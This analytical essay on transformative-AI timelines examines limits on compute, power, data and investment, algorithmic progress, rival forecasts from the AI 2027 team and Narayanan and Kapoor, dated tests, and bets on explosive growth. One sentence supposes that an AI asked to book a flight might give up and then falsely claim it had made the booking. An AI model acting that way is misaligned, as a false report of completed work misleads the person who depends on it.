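In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) made this argument under the heading "It's this decade or bust". He measured progress in tenfold increases in "effective compute", which combines a model's training compute with the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year.

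He doubted that this could last. The largest computing cluster might cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, and after that, spending could rise little faster than the economy. Chip makers had also made a large one-time gain by designing chips specifically for AI. Research teams had expanded quickly and found many of the easier improvements to algorithms.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in effective compute has a 5% chance of producing transformative AI. While effective compute grows tenfold every year, the chance is 5% a year. If a tenfold increase later takes five years, the chance falls to about 1% a year. Even someone who expects transformative AI to take decades would then give it a higher chance of arriving in each year of the late 2020s than in any later year.

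Aschenbrenner's forecast therefore includes a slowdown, unlike the forecasts that airliners would keep getting faster. If the rapid growth ends without transformative AI, his argument implies a much longer wait. But it assumes that effective compute is what AI lacks. If transformative AI needs a discovery that more computing power would not make more likely, the growth of these inputs is a poor guide to when it will arrive.

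### How large could a training run be by 2030?

In its 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Epoch AI asked whether the growth could last even until the end of the decade. Training compute was rising about fourfold a year, and the largest models had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Six more years at that pace would bring the largest models to about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The increase from the much cruder GPT-2 to GPT-4 was similar.

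The study estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Largest training run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing results between chips | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Power seemed likely to run short first. Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 model with 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 operations would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double the efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. A single site might have 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030, so developers would probably have to spread a run of that size across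 several sites.

Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but transmission lines typically take about ten years. The main limits on chip supply were shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of factories that can join this memory to processors.

Data was the most uncertain constraint. The largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the public web had about 500 trillion. A developer who used 30 times as much text would normally make the model 30 times larger too, so the available text would support about 900 times as much training compute. If training compute grew fourfold a year, developers would use up the text in about five years. Images and video might allow training runs ten times larger still. AI could also write training data, although Epoch AI estimated that this might double the cost of training.

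The last constraint is the time training takes, and it is further off than the others. A model learns from its data in batches and must finish one batch before it starts the next. Larger models have more layers, and in the largest runs, exchanging results between chips would add a delay of a few hundred millionths of a second at each layer. Adding chips does not remove these delays, so at some size a model would take too long to train.

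Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations was likely to be feasible. It did not predict that anyone would pay for one, since the chips would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What has happened since 2024?

The supply of chips has grown quickly enough. Epoch AI had calculated that the largest run would need the equivalent of almost 20 million Nvidia H100 chips. For one company to have that many, the world would need about 100 million. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them that year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the total will pass 100 million during 2027.

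Manufacturers still can't supply enough AI chips to meet demand, and the price of renting one rose by about 30% in early 2026. Memory is also scarce. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. AI companies can outbid phone makers for what remains, but each further doubling of their orders will be harder to meet by taking memory from other buyers.

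Power capacity has roughly kept to Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, whose central estimate was that American data centres could have 90 gigawatts by 2030. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports about 50 gigawatts installed and 36 under construction, or 86 in total. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 two years later, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, still considers access to power the main obstacle in many places, because permits and grid connections can take several years.

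Developers have also found ways to improve models without more human text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports on three versions of Claude Sonnet that predicted text almost equally well after the first stage of training. After reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Such methods make a shortage of text less of a threat, at least in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers.

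Research staff cannot grow at the recent rate for long either. Anthropic's workforce has been growing about threefold a year and OpenAI's about 1.7-fold. A company of 5,000 people that tripled its staff every year would employ about 400,000 after four years, far more than the number of experienced AI researchers available to hire. Developers would have to rely on AI to do more of the research.

Another reason to expect slower growth at the leading companies is that they have been increasing their computing power faster than the world as a whole by taking a larger share of its chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple it each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, their computing power can grow only about as fast as the world's supply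 of chips.

### How long can spending grow at this rate?

Several estimates put current AI spending at somewhat under a trillion dollars a year. In *AI's compute wars* (2026), Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Fortune (2026) estimated $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for a wider group that included OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI expects total investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, about 3% of US output, and reports that the big cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year.

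The table shows the first year in which AI investment would exceed each share of US output if investment starts at 3% of output in 2026 and the economy grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Yearly growth in AI investment | Above 5% of output | Above 10% | Above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| 40% | 2028 | 2031 | 2033 |
| 20% | 2030 | 2036 | 2041 |

All private investment in the United States, including houses, factories and machinery, is now about 18% of output. If AI investment kept growing at its recent rate, it alone would exceed 18% of US output by 2030. This comparison is a little too strict, because companies build some data centres abroad and can raise money there. But even as a share of world output, AI investment would rise from about 1% in 2026 to 7% in 2030 and 11% in 2031.

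So the growth rate will almost certainly fall within a few years unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Investors who expected that would have a reason to keep spending. Epoch AI pointed out in 2024 that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, so machines that did even a modest part of their work would justify trillions of dollars of investment. The returns would have to come quickly, though, because spending that grows 70% a year nearly triples every two years.

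If investment grew only as fast as the economy, at about 5% a year, computing power would still increase because AI chips have been delivering about 30% more of it per dollar each year. Each year's new chips would add about 1.4 times as much computing power as the previous year's. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take about 29 years, compared with less than seven if it quadrupled every year.

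The slowdown would be gradual because companies keep the chips they have. If new computing capacity had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then stopped growing, the total stock would still rise by about 78% in the first year and 57% in the second, ignoring worn-out chips. A forum post, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, forecasts that training compute will grow fairly quickly until 2029–2031 and then little faster than chips improve. Epoch AI likewise sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029.

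### Will lenders keep paying?

Money could run short before power or chips do. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a typical 200-megawatt data centre costs about $8.2 billion: $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power equipment, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. American companies have announced or planned as much as 200 gigawatts of capacity for 2026–2032, equal to a thousand such sites. Building all of it would cost about $8.2 trillion.

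By his calculation, the $8.2 trillion would average about 2.8% of US output a year, compared with 2.4% for railways between 1865 and 1890, 1.6% for the interstate highways and 0.8% for the telecoms boom around 2000. That total includes everything companies have announced, but in a boom they rarely build all of it.

Coinlive reports that JPMorgan has a lower forecast of $5.5 trillion through 2030. Both forecasts imply that growth will slow well before 2030. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2026 and rose by 70% a year, it would total almost $19 trillion by the end of 2030.

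JPMorgan expects borrowing to pay for about $4.1 trillion of its total. The cloud companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but they now increasingly rent them from outside investors, who often borrow 70–80% of the cost of the buildings and power equipment. Columbia Business School puts the debt for one Meta project in Van Nieuwerburgh's paper at roughly $27 billion. These arrangements raise money quickly, but they leave many lenders dependent on a few tenants, and AI chips lose value much faster than railway track.

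Investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite share index fell by 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (November 2026). 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip makers' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Later in November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, and called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year.

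None of this had yet reduced the leading developers' spending. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But data centres take years to plan and build, so a fall in investors' confidence would take time to affect the supply of chips.

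### Can better algorithms take over?

Recent models have needed less training compute than outsiders thought. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were the most capable models in the world at the time. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in models' abilities.

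Fourfold growth from the largest models of 2024 would have led to about 8 × 10^26 operations in 2026, at least eight times what most Claude models used. The comparison is imperfect because the trend describes the largest models, while Kaplan was describing most of Anthropic's. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the figures under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that the biggest Claude models may have used more, and suspects that one of the smaller models learned partly from a bigger one. If so, the smaller model's total leaves out some of the computing power that made it good.

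A single training run also accounts for only a small part of Anthropic's spending on computing. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice and rents for $2.50 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $170 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter. The rest goes to serving customers, other training runs and the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

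Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in training compute, this makes effective compute grow 24-fold a year. Algorithms contribute a little over half of that gain on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* similarly attributes perhaps 60–80% of AI progress to algorithms.

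The table shows what could happen if growth in computing power fell to 1.4-fold a year. The last column compares the pace of progress with today's, again on a logarithmic scale.

| If efficiency gains ... | Growth in compute | Gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Pace compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue as before | 1.4-fold | 6-fold | 8-fold | 66% |
| come half as fast | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.4-fold | 38% |
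| slow as much as compute does | 1.4-fold | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 23% |

If improvements in algorithms do not depend on growing computing power, progress slows by only a third, and most of the reason for Aschenbrenner's deadline disappears. If they depend on it completely, progress falls to less than a quarter of its present pace.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers need large experiments. The earlier rough calculation, which gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight in AI research, points towards the lower rows of the table, as does the old tendency for hardware and software to improve at similar rates. Developers would still have an enormous stock of chips to experiment with, but they have probably found the easier improvements first, so a slowly growing stock would support smaller gains each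 year.

AI's growing role in its own research could offset slower growth in inputs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress could speed up even if training runs grow little, because AI is taking over more of the work on algorithms. More capable AI systems might choose better experiments and get more from the same chips, but outsiders have no direct measurement of this.

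### What would a slowdown mean?

Slower growth in computing power would not by itself show that the AI forecasters had made the mistake of extrapolating the technology of the day. Aschenbrenner expects growth to slow, and comparing AI spending with the size of the economy suggests the same. A forecaster would have made the mistake by assuming that training compute would quadruple every year until 2040, which would mean another 270-million-fold increase from 2026.

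If AI's abilities kept improving quickly after growth in computing power slowed, that would show that algorithms can sustain progress, and the end of the spending boom would matter much less than Aschenbrenner thought. If AI's abilities also improved more slowly, and people were still doing the essential parts of AI research, forecasts of transformative AI within a few years would look much less credible. Such AI could still arrive later, perhaps with the 1% chance each year used in the example above.

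It would be most damaging to the forecasters if, before inputs ran short, developers carried out training runs thousands of times larger than GPT-4's and gained little from them. The obstacle would then be in the technology itself, and more money or power would not remove it.

A financial crash would be harder to interpret. It could stop the growth in 2027 or 2028, before anyone had trained a model with 2 × 10^29 operations, so nobody would learn what such a model could do. American railway companies suffered a similar crash in 1873, when investors who had lent too much stopped lending, but the country's railway network still more than doubled in length by 1890. If AI investment recovered in the same way, rapid growth in inputs would resume a few years later, and the test that Aschenbrenner expected around 2030 would move into the 2030s.

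## What observations would settle the question, and by when?

A test that depends on the supply of chips could slip by years, so it helps to have others. In July 2025 people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for a near-term question on which they strongly disagreed and, to their surprise, found none. Asterisk published the resulting joint essay in November 2025. Its writers still disagreed "wildly" about the long run, but they had similar expectations for the next few years.

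An event that both sides expect cannot show which side is right. However, AI has advanced beyond some of the essay's forecasts since it appeared, and one side has abandoned another forecast.

### What did both sides expect?

Five of the essay's eleven points are forecasts. Most concern the period before "strong AGI", by which the authors mean AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. It would also have to learn on the job and cope with new situations. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived.

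| What both sides expected | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automating parts of AI research speeds it up, but not dramatically | Until strong AGI | In doubt, since METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in pace |
| AI is mostly a tool and can't work alone for long | Until strong AGI | Wrong in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents worked on one proof for 88 hours |
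| Industries adopt AI gradually | Until strong AGI | Right so far, with about a quarter of US businesses using it |
| AI may beat experts on every benchmark the leading companies were reporting | 2027 or 2028 | On course |
| AI can't independently discover new science | Early 2029 | Already wrong, if mathematics counts |
| Strong AGI has probably not arrived | Early 2029 | The *AI 2027* team no longer expects this |
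| AI may still fail at simple errands | End of 2029 | Too early to judge |
| AI matters at least as much as the internet | None | Too early to judge |

The forecast about science now looks the weakest, because AI produced mathematical proofs in 2026. People still chose the questions, and a proof is not an experiment, so it is debatable whether this was "science" or was done "independently". But both camps expected AI to be incapable of such discoveries in 2029, and it is hard to believe that they expected anything like these proofs in 2026. Although they agreed with each other, they made the same error as most other forecasters at the time.

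Neither the *AI 2027* team nor Narayanan and Kapoor would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably carry out the request "book me a flight to Paris" on an ordinary website. An AI might get lost on the website, give up and then claim to have made the booking, whereas a travel agent's mistakes are usually smaller, such as choosing an inconvenient flight. The *AI 2027* team thought developers would plausibly fix such failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

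### Where do the two sides part?

Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with *AI 2027* begins with how strong AGI could be built. They do not think a company can develop it in a laboratory by making language models larger. They think it depends on an AI's surroundings as well as its design, and that developing it would require long interaction with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research.

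Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change over many decades. They also agree that their framework will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys strong AGI by November 2035, ten years after the essay.

In the essay, the *AI 2027* team agreed, "though only barely", that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, they gave forecasts for an earlier deadline, with odds ranging from 35% to 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

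*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch's model of explosive growth. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil puts it at around 20%. The outcome would do little to show which of them is the better forecaster. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50%, AI reaching that level before 2029 is 2.5 times as likely on his view as on Erdil's, and AI not reaching it is 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's view as on his.

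Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he also made predictions for 2027 that outsiders can check easily. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and AI that can control robots well enough to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. The robotics prediction matters more to the economic argument, because automating office work alone could not sustain rapid growth.

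### Which tests would separate them?

The table below turns the dispute into tests with dates. The thresholds for output and employment are round numbers that fall between the rival forecasts. Forecasters or bettors proposed the other thresholds.

| Test | Threshold | Date | Forecasts of rapid change | Normal-technology view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | A leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | End of 2027 | Probably met | Not met |
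| Routine tasks | AI books flights on ordinary websites as reliably as a travel agent | End of 2029 | Met, on the dates given in November 2026 | Probably not met |
| US output | Output, after inflation, rises more than 8% above its previous peak in a year | End of 2030 | Met, if growth reaches 10–15% | Not met, with growth of 2–3% |
| US employment | The share of adults in work falls sharply while output rises | End of 2030 | Probably met, if strong AGI has arrived | Not met |
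| Growth bet | US output per person rises 15% above its previous peak in a year | End of 2033 | More than a 20% chance | Very unlikely |
| Strong AGI | A developer has built it and people are using it | November 2035 | Probably met | Not met |

The research test comes soonest but is hard to judge from outside. Only the company knows what its AI researchers can do alone, and Anthropic has already redacted much of METR's evidence. The result could also be inconclusive. A reader of the joint essay asked the *AI 2027* team whether AI would still count as a normal technology if it did 60–70% of AI research tasks but people still supplied the new ideas. If machines did that share instantly and the remaining tasks took as long as before, research would go about 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast. That would be a large change, but it would not show that progress could keep accelerating.

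METR could learn more by repeating, in late 2027, its study of Anthropic. Progress should still be running at about 1.9 times its old rate if better tools gave research a single boost, and much faster if the gains compound. METR's confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so a new estimate of 2.5 would prove little, but an estimate of 4 would be hard to explain as a single boost.

Routine tasks have become a stricter test of the *AI 2027* team's forecasts. When its members expected strong AGI in the 2030s, an AI that couldn't book a flight in 2029 would have been consistent with their forecasts. If AI is going to surpass experts at virtually everything by 2028, it should be able to book a flight in 2029.

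Output and employment are most informative together, because a recession lowers both. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output would rise while employment fell. The share of adults in work is a better measure than the unemployment rate, which leaves out people who have stopped looking for a job. The 8% threshold is above the US economy's growth of roughly 6% in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic.

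Scores on AI tests arrive sooner but are much less useful here. In a spring 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median member of the public expected AI to achieve 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2037, years later than the experts and superforecasters expected. If AI passes that mark in 2027, most of the people surveyed will have predicted too late a date, but the result won't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already expect AI to do very well on benchmarks.

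### What would the growth bet prove?

Benjamin Moll, who with Imas doubts that AI will soon bring double-digit growth, has bet money on that view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which were agreed on 15–16 August. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, the philosopher who once doubted that we live at a decisive time. Andrew Ho, on Moll's side, staked $200,000 against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen.

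The stakes seem to have grown since. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which relies on a description by the economist Arnold Kling, gives Moll's stake in November as $80,000 against $20,000, the same four-to-one odds as in August. It puts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and the economist Robin Hanson on Moll's. Neither Patel nor Hanson was a party to the August agreement.

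MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US output per person after inflation is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. Measuring from the peak prevents a recovery from a recession from counting as growth. If output per person fell by 10% and then rose by 17%, it would be only about 5% above its old peak. The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statisticians ever include AI systems.

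The odds imply a break-even probability. If p is the chance of such a year, MacAskill's average gain under the August terms is:

$40,000 × p − $10,000 × (1 − p) = $50,000 × p − $10,000

On average, MacAskill breaks even if the true chance is 20%, gains $5,000 if it is 30%, and loses $7,500 if it is 5%. So the bet suggests that MacAskill thinks the chance is above 20% and Moll thinks it is below, but not by how much. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), whose author would side with Moll, calls it a "genuine and important disagreement".

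The calculation treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever wins. But if growth reached 15%, people would be getting much richer, so an extra dollar might matter less to them. If it were worth half as much, the break-even probability would rise from 20% to 33%. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity that works on AI safety or other threats to humanity, and might come too late to do much good.

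An older bet avoids part of this problem by using shares instead of dollars. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a bet that Matthew Barnett wins if world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before January 2043. His opponent then owes him the current value of shares that cost $4,000 in July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett owes the value of $1,000 worth of the same shares. If the shares would be worth three times as much with explosive growth as without it, Barnett breaks even at a probability of about 8%. Bryan Caplan, the economist with the perfect record on Dan Luu's list, has made a similar bet against Barnett.

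Moll could win his bet even if AI transformed the economy. If growth per person averaged 10% a year from 2027 to 2033, Americans would end up almost twice as rich, yet MacAskill's side would lose. The fastest of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, with total growth of 15.4%, would also fall just short if the population grew by half a percent a year. The bet would therefore be decisive only if MacAskill won, because Moll would win with growth of either 2% or 10%.

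### What do people expect of 2030?

In the autumn of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that about 80% of each group it surveyed expected the world at the end of 2030 to look "much like" it did in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). This figure is a share of people, not a probability, so it would include both someone who thinks an ordinary 2030 is 60% likely and someone who thinks it is 99% likely.

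"Much like" is also too vague to judge in 2030. Smartphones and the pandemic changed daily life a great deal, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the world still looked much the same afterwards.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, the median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year. The institute compares this with typical forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The median respondents also expected the share of people working or looking for work to fall slightly, by about as much as an ageing population would cause anyway. They therefore expected AI to add about half a percentage point to growth, but they answered before the breakthroughs of mid-2026.

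Some newer forecasts fall between 2.5% and the insiders' double-digit figures. The economist Gad Levanon expects average growth of 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. At a Harvard event in September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said that current models and ways of using them could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, according to a Chinese-language account (赵, 2026, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”*). Growth of 4% in 2030 would exceed the most cautious forecasts but fall far short of explosive growth.

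Anthropic's Jack Clark has said that US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under "singularity-like" conditions, though he called the idea outlandish. The economy now produces about $33 trillion a year, and if it keeps growing by 5% a year, including inflation, it will reach about $40 trillion in four years. If Clark's figure also includes inflation, it is only about 10% higher. A useful forecast has to specify whether it includes inflation, as the bettors' does.

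### How far should a result change someone's mind?

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' final estimate of the chance of explosive growth by 2100, using a threshold of 15%, was 2.5%, while AI experts' was 25%. By Bayes' rule, both groups should multiply their odds by ten if they see evidence that is ten times as likely when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't. The superforecasters' odds of 1 to 39 would become 10 to 39, or about 20%, and the AI experts' odds of 1 to 3 would become 10 to 3, or about 77%.

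| Evidence | Someone who starts at 2.5% | Someone who starts at 25% | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 25% | 22.5 |
| One result ten times likelier if explosive growth is coming | 20% | 77% | 57 |
| Two such results | 72% | 97% | 25 |
| One result ten times likelier if it isn't | 0.3% | 3.2% | 3 |

One strong result widens the gap between the two people's estimates, because only one of them now thinks explosive growth is likely. A second result raises both estimates above 50%, provided it does not have the same cause as the first.

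If the camps differ mainly in their starting beliefs, as Asterisk suggests, they could still come to agree eventually, but one impressive year may not be enough to bring them together.

Success and failure on the same test can carry very different weight as evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI research has a 60% chance of being automated by the end of 2027 if the forecasts of rapid change are broadly right, and a 3% chance if they aren't. Automation by that date would multiply the odds in favour of those forecasts by 20, while a miss would divide them by only about 2.4, because a miss had a 40% chance even if the forecasts were broadly right.

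The growth bet is even more lopsided, because explosive growth could come after 2033 but before 2100. Suppose that, if it is coming by 2100, there is a one in five chance that it starts in time for MacAskill to win. A win for Moll would then lower a 25% probability of explosive growth by 2100 only to 21%. Sceptics will therefore need several such tests to come out their way, while one could prove right the people who expect rapid change.

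### What could mislead observers?

Building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them proves useful. AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the four quarters to September 2026, according to a Business Today figure that EconoTimes repeats. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies plan to spend $500 billion more than they did in 2026. If they did so within a year and bought everything from American suppliers, the increase would add about 1.5 points to growth. The effect would be smaller in practice because many of the chips come from abroad and output statistics subtract imports.

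A boom like this could make AI seem to be transforming the economy when it has automated very little, and a crash could hide real automation. In a survey described by Econbrowser, macroeconomists expected growth to continue and most often chose 2029 or later for the start of the next recession. They thought its most likely cause was a collapse in AI spending. A recession that began in 2029 would depress the output figures for 2030 even if AI were getting better at people's jobs. Productivity in industries that use AI but don't build it would give a clearer signal.

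Those industries may show no effect for a while. US unemployment was 4.1% in September 2026, and there had been no clear jump in productivity. McCrory explains this with a "J-curve", in which firms first pay to reorganise their data and work, and see the benefits only later. That may be right, but it would fit almost any disappointing figure. The explanation is testable only with a date by which productivity should have turned upwards.

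Official statistics will also miss some of AI's benefits. Moll and Imas acknowledge that output may not fully reflect how much better off AI makes people. If someone asks a free chatbot a legal question instead of paying a lawyer $300, measured spending falls by $300, even though the person gets the answer and keeps the money. One version of Barnett's bet partly avoids this problem because he can also win if the world's energy consumption rises 30% above its previous peak in a year. Statisticians can measure energy without deciding what an AI's advice is worth. But this measure could miss explosive growth too, because a more efficient economy might grow quickly without using so much more energy.

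A deliberate slowdown would be harder to correct for. Smith (2026), in *Roundup #88*, reports that concern about AI risk spread across the United States in September, and lists the Trump administration and investors among those who oppose slowing down. If governments restricted AI in 2027, slow growth in 2030 would no longer show that AI was unable to speed up growth. The August terms of the growth bet make no exception for this, so Moll would still win. The *AI 2027* team's latest forecasts reasonably make one, but a minor regulation could then become an excuse for a missed date. Forecasters could prevent this by specifying in advance how large a slowdown would cancel the forecast.

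Both sides can also move their dates. Kokotajlo moved his later after publishing *AI 2027* and has since moved them earlier again. Each change may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but a forecaster can go on expecting the decisive event within a few years indefinitely. The fairest method is to grade every forecast by the date its author first gave, as the *AI 2027* team has done for the scenario's numbers.

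Narayanan and Kapoor could also avoid conceding, because they define strong AGI partly by its surroundings. In 2035 they could argue that a system with extraordinary abilities does not qualify until hospitals and courts have learned to use it. The two camps said in their joint essay that they were working on measures that would show which of their predicted futures was arriving. The most useful measure would be a list of jobs that an AI must be able to learn and do without help, assessed by an independent judge whom both sides accept before the results are known.
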